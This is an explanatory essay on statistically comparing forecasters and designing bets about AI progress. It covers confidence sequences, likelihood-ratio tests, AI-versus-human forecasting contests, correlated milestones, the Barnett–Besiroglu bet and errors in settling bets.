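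Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, offer two related solutions. One is a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval for the average score difference after every question. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one chosen time, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every time. Anyone can therefore check the results after each question and stop whenever they like, but the intervals are wider. In a simulation of 10,000 questions whose true probabilities changed abruptly, the confidence sequences never missed the true difference, while the chance that an ordinary interval had missed it at least once rose far above 5% and was still climbing at the end.

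The other solution is a bet against a claim, such as the claim that Ben is at least as good as Anna on average. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and whose money after t questions is

exp(λS − ψ(λ)V).

Here S is Anna's total lead in score so far, V measures how much the score differences have varied, and λ sets how boldly the sceptic bets. The charge ψ(λ) is large enough that, if the claim is true, the sceptic's expected final wealth is at most $1, whenever she stops. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call this process an e-process. It works like Shafer's bets for measuring evidence, but it doesn't assume that either forecaster has the right probabilities. To test whether either forecaster is better, with a total error of 5%, the sceptic runs one bet against each forecaster and waits for either bet to reach $40.

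The judge of a bet normally wants to know which forecaster was better on average. Choe and Ramdas contrast their method with an earlier one by Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel, which tests whether one forecaster is at least as good on every question. Rejecting that claim shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is rarely surprising when two people work independently.

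Choe and Ramdas used their method to compare forecasts from the news site FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from Las Vegas betting odds, across 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Vegas's average Brier score was better by 0.0006 to 0.0027 (final 95% interval). A sceptic who started with $1 and bet against the claim that Vegas was no better would have ended with $2,979, which is very strong evidence of a tiny difference in skill.

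The interval favoured Vegas only from about the 10,000th game. For comparison, if the Vegas probabilities were exactly right, a lead in the middle of the interval would mean that FiveThirtyEight typically missed by about 4 points, and an ordinary fixed-sample test would need about 4,800 games to detect that lead with 80% power.

A short run of the same games could easily have misled an observer. For the seven games of the 2019 World Series, Choe and Ramdas also list the forecasts of an imaginary Washington Nationals fan, who gave his team a 60% to 80% chance of winning each game. The Nationals won four games, and the fan's average Brier score was 0.274. Vegas scored 0.295 and FiveThirtyEight 0.302, while a forecaster who said 50% every time would have beaten all three with 0.250. Over the full ten years, forecasting 50% every time scored worse than Vegas by between 0.007 and 0.011.

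### What theory guarantees

Economists have studied whether any test can reliably identify the better forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky recount Sandroni's proof that, when one forecaster is tested alone, a charlatan who randomises his forecasts can pass any test that true experts reliably pass. Comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes is more promising, and Kavaler and Smorodinsky set three conditions for doing it properly.

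- **Anonymity:** swapping the forecasters' names swaps their ranks and changes nothing else.
- **Freedom from error:** if Anna has the right probabilities, the test will rarely end up strongly favouring Ben. The limit is precise. Anna's probability for the results that leave the test at least 95% confident in Ben can be no more than 1/19 of Ben's probability for them.
- **Reasonableness:** if something happens to which Anna gave much more probability than Ben did, the test must have some chance of ending up in her favour.

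The test they propose is the likelihood ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

confidence in Anna = Anna's probability for all the outcomes / (Anna's probability + Ben's probability).

This is the confidence of a bystander who trusted both equally at the start. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this test meets all three conditions and is essentially the only one that does. Any other test that meets them may give different figures along the way but must settle on the same final confidence. This is a good reason to judge bets by the likelihood ratio rather than by counting wins.

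A good test needs a suitable threshold as well as the likelihood ratio. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, had earlier proposed a test that picks whichever forecaster has the higher likelihood. They showed that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, either the test picks him or the other person's forecasts end up close to his. Kavaler and Smorodinsky object that the test can pick a winner on almost no evidence. Suppose Anna correctly gives an event a 90% chance, Ben gives it 100%, and they agree on every later question. If the event happens, as it will nine times out of ten, the test permanently ranks Ben above Anna on a likelihood ratio of only 1.11.

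Their own test also comes with a guarantee, which involves a small number ε and a fixed number of questions K. If ε is 0.05 and Anna has the right probabilities, then with a chance of at least 95%, either Ben's forecasts are within 5 points of hers on all but K questions, or the test settles on her with at least 95% confidence. K depends only on ε, so the same K works for every pair of forecasters and every kind of event.

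The proof shows that K exists but does not give a useful value for it. In the earlier calculation, two forecasters who differ by 5 points around 50% need about 600 questions on average to reach 20:1, which sets a rough lower limit of several hundred on K when ε is 0.05. The theorem is therefore of little practical use for a bet on ten milestones unless the forecasts are far apart.

Sometimes even an endless series of questions cannot show for certain who is the better forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, show that no error-free test is guaranteed to identify the better forecaster if neither person's forecasts rule out what the other's allow over the whole infinite sequence. This happens when disagreements fade quickly. Suppose Anna rightly says 50% on every question, while Ben is wrong by 10 points on the first question, 5 on the second, 2.5 on the third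 and so on. The expected evidence from all the questions together is about 0.04 bits. Two people who update on the same AI news may converge similarly, in which case most of the evidence about who was better will come from their early forecasts.

### AI systems against human forecasters

Contests between AI systems and people test these numbers in practice, because the organisers ask many questions and publish the scores. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems answer about fifty questions a season. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discussed a tournament in which humans took the top two places and an AI came third. The post called the two groups statistically tied, because luck plays a large part in every such competition. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial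 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

That result is weak evidence about which of the leading entrants is best. In Bosse's simulation, a clearly worse forecaster won 8% to 24% of contests of this length against a single opponent, and the Cup had hundreds of entrants. The order also changed in the last two weeks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August with humans in second and third place. They finished third and fourth.

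Metaculus also runs a longer series in which a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, competes with a team of bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast. The Pros answer only some of the questions. They forecast 96 of 348 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus, and 99 of 297 in spring 2026. The organisers take each team's median forecast and compare log scores on the questions both teams answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for six seasons. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the bots did worse.

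| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

About a hundred questions were enough to detect the large gaps of 2025, but not to detect a gap in the last quarter of 2024. The 95% interval for that quarter, over 96 weighted questions, ran from −18.8 to 1, which includes zero. If the true gap was 8.9 and scores varied as much as they did that quarter, the organisers would have needed about 240 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

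For summer 2026 Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval for the gap from roughly −6.6 to 6.1, so the bots could have been noticeably better or worse than the Pros. A season this noisy has 80% power only for gaps of about 9 points or more. Detecting a true Pro lead of 0.26 points with the same power would take about 1,200 times as many questions, and a lead that small would have little practical importance.

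The series does support the conclusion that the bots have caught up considerably. They gained nearly 20 points between the second quarter of 2025 and summer 2026, which is more than three standard errors even if the 2025 season was as noisy as the last quarter of 2024. Changes in the questions between seasons matter less here than they would for ordinary scores, because both teams answer the same questions each season. The bots also changed, so pooling the seasons would enlarge the sample only by adding forecasts from earlier bots.

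Individual rankings are less certain than the comparison between teams. Metaculus reported that the top ten bots in spring 2026 had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. The average interval was wider than the 5.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of those scores.

#### Parity and the absence of a significant difference

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. A one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, built by Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

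A large p-value shows only that the test failed to find a difference, which would often happen in a small contest even if the forecasters differed greatly in skill. Showing that two forecasters are equally good requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. Suppose their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points on events near 50/50, and a Brier score difference of 0.01 would matter. If they really are equally good, they need about 1,050 questions for an 80% chance that the 95% interval stays within that margin, compared with 784 to detect a true difference of 0.01.

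The Forecasting Research Institute also lists a weakness that more questions would not fix. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would compare with AI systems on later questions. The unpredictability of the events therefore does not automatically cancel out of the comparison, and the result depends on how well the institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

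Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its paper *Not So Fast* reports that AI models have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, but concedes that the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large leads in the Metaculus contests, but the leads were no longer large in the two seasons of 2026. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection to the old human forecasts is sound.

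#### Larger samples

Comparisons between AI systems can use far more questions, since no person has to make the forecasts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions and settle them a few months later. Among the models they tested, all from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 0.155.

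The 95% intervals for GPT-5 (0.141 to 0.157) and GPT-5 Mini (0.146 to 0.163) overlap for most of their length, but the data separate the models better than this overlap suggests, because both answered the same questions and much of the luck affected them equally. To allow for this, Bosse and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of questions at random from the original set and compared the two models on each. GPT-5 did better in 99.1% of the draws. Anna and Ben should likewise calculate the difference between their scores on each question and put an interval around the average difference, instead of comparing two separate intervals.

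Bosse and colleagues used a random subset of 500 questions to test whether Gemini 3 Pro would forecast better if an agent first broke each question into smaller ones. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the new method won in 94.4% of the draws. They call the improvement significant, but 94.4% corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true improvement is 0.009, they would have needed about 1,550 questions to detect it with 80% power.

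Even with AI assistance, an expert took an average of 13 minutes to settle each question in a subset of 100. At that rate, it would take about 170 hours to settle the 784 questions needed to tell a perfect forecaster from one who is wrong by 10 points.

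## Choosing questions on which the two forecasters disagree

Anna and Ben need fewer questions if they choose ones on which their probabilities are far apart. They also have to consider how long each question takes to resolve. They can compare candidates by

evidence rate = expected evidence / years until the question resolves.

Suppose Anna gives 90% and Ben 10% to an event that they can check only in ten years. The expected evidence is 2.54 bits, or 0.25 bits a year. A question on which they give 60% and 40% yields 0.12 bits, but if it resolves in three months, the rate is 0.47 bits a year. The second question is the better choice if they can find another like it every three months.

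Few questions about AI both provoke wide disagreement and can be answered early, because people who disagree about where AI is heading often agree about what will happen next year.

### Why rival views predict the same near future

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding such questions in 2021, before they settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky described his own scenario as business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth until the growth itself ended the world. Until then, both would forecast by extending existing trends. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. They discussed revenue from machine translation, the spread of romantic chatbots and the sources of AI profits, but Yudkowsky cared much less than Christiano about such quantities. At one point they counted two usable signs. Very fast economic growth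 before any catastrophe would favour Christiano, and an early Olympiad gold would favour Yudkowsky.

They also made different kinds of prediction. Christiano expected most trends to stay smooth. Yudkowsky thought any given trend might continue or break, and that people can identify the smooth ones only in hindsight. Christiano suggested collecting five questions on which he gave a 5% chance of a surprise and Yudkowsky gave 20%. If none of the surprises happened, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favour would be (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or 2.4. To reach an average ratio of 20:1 in favour of whoever was right, they would have needed about 32 such questions if that was Christiano and about 21 if it was Yudkowsky.

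*MIRI Conversations*, a summary of these debates, attributes some of the difficulty to the participants speaking past each other. But some of their disagreements had no near-term consequences to bet on. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger raised the possibility of an undiscovered algorithm that could reason scientifically as well as a person without enormous computing power. He pointed out that whether it exists is a fact about the physical world. Two people could disagree about that fact and still make identical forecasts until somebody found the algorithm.

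Christiano claimed that his view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also applied to ordinary near-term questions, and he suspected that Yudkowsky's view did not. If he was right, bets on those questions could count against Christiano's view but would not test Yudkowsky's.

Views can also overlap because one person gives some weight to the other's. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave about a one-third chance to a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt jump in AI capabilities. If an opponent were certain of a fast takeoff and agreed with Christiano about what one would look like, Christiano's probability for any outcome would be at least a third of the opponent's. The likelihood ratio against him could therefore never exceed 3:1, however many questions they asked. To get stronger evidence, they would have to test the fast-takeoff hypothesis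 directly against the gradual one, leaving out how much weight each person gives them.

#### The 2026 panel forecasts

The same pattern appears in a much larger group. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), three groups forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and when a model would first achieve 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more.

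| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The superforecasters' and the public's median forecasts for 2026 differed by half an hour, but their median dates for reaching the eight-hour mark differed by nine years. Going from 3.5 hours to 8 within about two years would mean a doubling every 20 months, while going from 3 hours to 8 in about ten years would mean a doubling every seven years. These rates are rough, because each median comes from a separate question and may not describe any one person's expectations.

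When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months to go, the record had passed the public's median and come close to the other two. A final figure far above all three would favour whoever had given the most probability to large values, but we can't tell from the medians who that was. Such questions may also be difficult to settle, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

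#### Finding the real disagreement

A slow forecaster may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but consider them weak evidence of when AI will change the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that transformative AI is decades away. In the survey the article covers, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group that expected it later made slightly more accurate forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

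Anna and Ben would therefore learn more from asking how far benchmark progress carries over to work that is harder to check. METR's November 2026 tests included such work, asking models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster who expects AI to take over research soon should expect useful designs within a year or two, while a sceptic can accept every benchmark trend and still expect most of the designs to fail.

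People can search for such questions systematically. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about faster AI research, partly to find where experts disagree most (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). Anna and Ben could do the same on a small scale. Each would privately write down probabilities for fifty candidate questions. Then they would calculate how much evidence each question should provide and keep the few that should provide the most.

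The forecasters should research those few questions and revise their answers before betting, because some of the widest gaps on a long list will come from careless guesses. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano raised his forecast from 4% to 8% after looking at past problems. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, this cut the expected evidence from 0.16 bits to 0.05, but the smaller figure better reflected how much they disagreed.

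### Correlated milestones

Adding questions helps less when their outcomes tend to go the same way. Let ρ be the correlation between any two outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of n equally correlated outcomes varies by luck as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten milestones with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. As the number of milestones grows, the effective sample size approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds two.

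| Correlation | 10 questions count as | 100 questions count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

AI milestones are correlated because more computing power, better training methods and more investment make nearly all of them more likely, including most of the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage chose. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the mathematics and computer-use benchmarks in its survey correlate with their scores on the coding, research and cybersecurity ones, perhaps because all five reflect a single underlying capability. This correlation is across models, so it doesn't give the value of ρ for a set of forecasts, but it suggests that ρ is well above zero.

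In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scored ten predictions she had made in January 2026 about an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. By August, progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in game play and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The ten predictions provided much less evidence than ten unrelated ones would have, because the two tasks in each field were related by design. For example, making a festival-quality ten-minute film requires nearly everything needed to make a coherent four-minute video.

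Treating correlated questions as independent can greatly overstate how strongly the results favor one forecaster. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that progress over the next three years will be either fast or slow, and that each of ten milestones has an 88% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 12% chance if it is slow. They disagree only about the pace. Anna gives fast progress a 75% chance, and Ben gives it 25%. Anna therefore gives each milestone a 69% chance and Ben gives it 31%, and the correlation between any two milestones is about 0.5.

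If all ten happen, multiplying the ten ratios gives nearly 3,000:1 for Anna. The correct ratio is 3:1, because she gave fast progress only three times the probability that Ben did. The first milestone alone gives her 2.2:1, and the other nine add little. The effective sample size of 1.8 is only a rule of thumb here. Raising 2.2 to that power gives about 4:1, which is slightly too high but much closer than 3,000:1.

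Questions that are worded differently can still depend on the same event. Bosse and colleagues compared pairs of their AI-written questions on the same topic and found that 70% of the pairs concerned completely different events and only 2% were quite similar. But 121 of the questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could affect many of them. A correlation of just 0.05 between those questions would make them equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

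Anna and Ben can reduce the problem by choosing questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as one about household robots, one about company revenue and one about mathematics. They can also include questions on which Ben expects more progress than Anna does. An unexpectedly fast year then helps Anna on some questions and hurts her on others, so much of the shared luck cancels. But such a set would mainly test who knows which fields will move faster than others. To learn who is right about the overall pace, they need outcomes from several separate periods.

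### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded to a post which claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this greatly overstated. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.) They listed seven milestones:

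- An AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A developer trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ computing operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without using a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
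- An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from a dishwasher and stacks them, at close to human speed and without breaking any.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these milestones happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. A commenter, Tomás B., took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version and risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed at least a 75% chance of two or more milestones to break even on average.

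The "no more than one" rule made the bet riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looks from the list. If the seven milestones had been independent and equally likely, they would have needed each to have less than about a 23% chance by 2026, and less than about 34% by 2030, to expect a profit. Correlation helped them, because correlated milestones are more likely to nearly all fail together. With perfect correlation, the break-even chance for 2026 would have been 50%.

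#### Both concessions

Within months Google announced a large improvement on MATH. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He looked through the benchmark's problems, which he had not done before making the bet. He had relied on descriptions of it as a hard set of competition problems, but many required only substituting numbers into a formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do.

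By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023 because he preferred to settle a bet he would very probably lose. He did not claim that two milestones had already happened. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects, or that anyone would very soon spend $1 billion training one model. Helm-Burger accepted the concession but reserved the right to return the money if the world turned out unexpectedly well. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. At one point traders in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version. A later commenter noted that AI had passed all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, while the robot and self-driving ones were still open.

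#### What the result showed

In his retrospective, Barnett reviewed the milestones and thought only the dishwashing robot was still a good choice. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years. Computing power for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, fast enough to bring a $1 billion run before the deadline. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were simple. A program could pass all the APPS tests without being correct, and Christiano might have exaggerated how hard an Olympiad gold was. Barnett had also misjudged how far 100,000 miles is, since most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime.

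Most of these mistakes concern the contents of a test or a published trend that Barnett had not extended. They are good evidence that he had not prepared well, and a reason to trust his benchmark forecasts less. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will transform society. Barnett thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and when he took the 2030 bet he already thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing it. A loss would therefore favour Helm-Burger's forecast over his by less than 2:1, even if Helm-Burger had been certain of winning.

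The bet also did not contradict the claim that had prompted it. One critic pointed out that someone could see a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years without seeing a 75% chance of two milestones on this list. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should expect them. That was reasonable, but it also means that the milestones could easily happen while AGI was still distant. Suppose an observer thought two milestones by 2026 had a 90% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2035 and a 60% chance if it would arrive after 2050. If two milestones were then met, the likelihood ratio favoring arrival by 2035 over arrival after 2050 would be only 1.5.

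One reader argued that Barnett's early loss should persuade him that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for an AI that could do very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for one that would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. He attributed the remaining gap to possible delays such as regulation and war. By his account, most of the second change did not come from the MATH result, which had advanced his median for AGI by only a few years.

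Replacing MATH with something closer to what Barnett had imagined, as the commenter offered to do, would have made a better test. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset and had been too careless the first time. If he and his opponents had each given a probability for all seven milestones, readers could also have separated his mistakes about benchmarks from his apparently sounder judgement about robots.

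### Yes/no terms and numerical terms

Many questions about AI have a number for an answer, and a yes/no bet throws most of that number away. Suppose Anna and Ben both forecast a quantity with a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. Both curves have the same standard deviation, and their centres are d standard deviations apart. If one of the forecasts is right, then

expected evidence = 0.72 × d² bits.

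If the centres of Anna's and Ben's forecasts are one standard deviation apart, each outcome provides 0.72 bits of evidence on average, so about six independent outcomes reach the 20:1 standard. If they bet only on whether the result will fall above the midpoint, their probabilities are 69% and 31%. Each outcome then provides an average of 0.45 bits, and they need about ten.

The cutoff also has to be in the right place. If they set it two standard deviations above the midpoint, Anna, who has the higher forecast, gives yes a probability of 6.7% and Ben gives it 0.6%. They then need about 30 outcomes if Anna is right and 63 if Ben is. A bet on a spectacular milestone that both consider unlikely within the year has this problem.

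For example, suppose Anna expects the best time horizon next year to be 16 hours and Ben expects 8, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. A result of 32 hours favours Anna by 4.5:1, while 12 hours favours her by only 1.09:1. A yes/no bet with its cutoff at 11.3 hours would favour her by 2.2:1 in both cases.

By the same formula, the 2026 panel forecasts could reveal little about which group forecasts better. If each group's forecast had a standard deviation of half a doubling, the difference between the superforecasters' 3.5 hours and the public's 3 hours would provide 0.14 bits of evidence, and it would take about 30 independent questions like it to tell the two groups apart. For superforecasters and experts, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours, it would take more than 800.

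Numerical terms require both people to state how uncertain they are, and the verdict then depends on the exact shape of their curves. A very surprising result can produce a huge ratio just because one person's curve was slightly too narrow. Anna and Ben can limit this by dividing the possible results into a few ranges and giving each a probability. Four ranges, with cutoffs at the midpoint and one standard deviation on either side, give 0.63 bits per outcome, so about seven outcomes are enough.

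### Betting on later opinion

Some disagreements will have no clear outcome for decades, if ever. The parties can instead bet on what a panel of forecasters will believe at a later date. If the panel responds sensibly to new evidence, its opinion should move towards the correct side well before anyone can observe the outcome.

Scott Alexander made such a bet about the origins of COVID-19. He had argued that the virus had a natural origin, while his anonymous opponent or opponents thought it had leaked from a laboratory. Polls of superforecasters had leaned towards a natural origin, and the two sides bet on whether evidence from the next two years would shift those polls to favour a leak. In *Open Thread 446* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that the latest poll favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as before. He won $250,000, and Peter Miller, who had also taken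 part, won a similar amount. Alexander had kept the terms secret until then to avoid influencing the result.

The bet tested opinion about the virus's origin more than the origin itself. Alexander admitted that he was relying at least as much on a second belief, that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event and that people rarely change their minds without it. Someone who thought a laboratory leak was likely could have taken his side for the same reason.

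Suppose the polls had a 15% chance of shifting if the virus had leaked and a 5% chance if it had not. The absence of a shift then favours a natural origin by 0.95 / 0.85, or 1.12:1, which is 0.16 bits. A shift would have favoured a leak by 3:1.

Opinions about AI also move slowly on average. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Over nine months of rapid progress, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Individual forecasters can move faster. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

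A bet on a panel's later opinion is most useful when both forecasters expect clear evidence to appear and trust the panel to recognise it. They should bet on a change in opinion of the size that evidence would produce, and neither should be able to choose or lobby the panel's members.

### A worked menu for AI

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a fast forecaster expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years, while a slow forecaster expects benchmarks to keep improving but real work to change gradually. They consider five questions.

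1. Will the best 80% time horizon on METR's tests at least quadruple during 2027? METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, so continuing the trend would be more than enough.
2. Will the 80% time horizon on real work inside OpenAI at least quadruple during 2027? Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.
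3. Will METR estimate at the end of 2027 that Anthropic is improving its models at least three times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025? METR's estimate for October 2026 was about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.
4. Will there be an automated coder by the end of 2028? The AI Futures Project defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's forecasts became slightly shorter again in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
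5. Will most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel agree by the end of 2035 that AGI exists? The institute asks about AGI in this form, and requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. When a cell has two figures, the first applies if the fast forecaster is right and the second if the slow one is.

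| Question | Fast | Slow | Expected evidence (bits) | Wait (years) | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. METR benchmark horizon | 80% | 65% | 0.08 / 0.09 | 1 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| 2. OpenAI internal horizon | 70% | 15% | 1.11 / 0.94 | 1 | 1.11 / 0.94 |
| 3. Pace at Anthropic | 60% | 15% | 0.77 / 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 / 0.62 |
| 4. Automated coder | 65% | 5% | 1.90 / 1.18 | 2 | 0.95 / 0.59 |
| 5. Panel agrees on AGI | 75% | 10% | 1.72 / 1.37 | 9 | 0.19 / 0.15 |

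Although the benchmark question is the most familiar, it is the least useful because both forecasters expect rapid growth. The panel question comes closest to what they disagree about, but it yields less evidence in nine years than two rounds of the question about OpenAI.

A sensible choice would be questions 2, 3 and 4, plus new versions of 2 and 3 for 2028 at similar probabilities. If all five outcomes were independent, the expected evidence by the end of 2028 would be 5.6 bits if the fast forecaster is right and 4.3 if the slow one is, which is just about enough for the 20:1 standard either way. With a correlation of 0.5, however, the five outcomes count as only 1.7 independent ones, and the expected evidence falls to roughly 1.9 or 1.4 bits, a ratio of about 4:1 or 3:1.

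The two forecasters could recover part of the lost information by predicting the actual figures in questions 2 and 3 instead of betting on a cutoff. They would also need to agree on who decides whether an automated coder exists, since no company is likely to lay off its engineers to test this. Question 2 offers the most evidence per year, but it depends on OpenAI continuing to publish comparable data about its own work.

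## Errors in the measurement and in the settlement

The calculations so far assume that whoever settles the bet gets the outcome right. Sometimes the wrong side collects the money, because the test was faulty, the terms were ambiguous or the judge made a mistake. Bystanders see only the settlement, so they should compare the chances of a "yes" settlement, including a mistaken one, under Anna's forecast and under Ben's. If Anna gives the event a probability a, Ben gives it b, and the judge settles wrongly with probability e, then

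likelihood ratio after "yes" = (a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e) / (b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e).

Suppose Anna says 90%, Ben says 10% and one settlement in ten is wrong. The chance of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if Anna is right and 0.18 if Ben is. The ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6. Even if Anna had been certain that the event would happen and Ben certain that it would not, the ratio could not exceed

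(1 − e) / e,

which is 9 when e is 10%. For a single bet to reach the 20:1 standard, the chance of a wrong settlement must be no more than 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

| Chance of a wrong settlement | Highest possible ratio | Ratio at 99% against 1% | Ratio at 90% against 10% | Ratio at 60% against 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 99 | 9.0 | 1.50 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 | 8.3 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 19 | 16 | 6.1 | 1.44 |
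| 10% | 9 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.27 |

Errors weaken the evidence most when the two forecasts are far apart. A 1% error rate halves the likelihood ratio for forecasts of 99% and 1%, but barely changes it for forecasts of 60% and 40%. Even for the closer pair, though, a 10% error rate cuts the expected evidence per bet from 0.117 bits to 0.075, so the test needs about 58 independent bets instead of 37.

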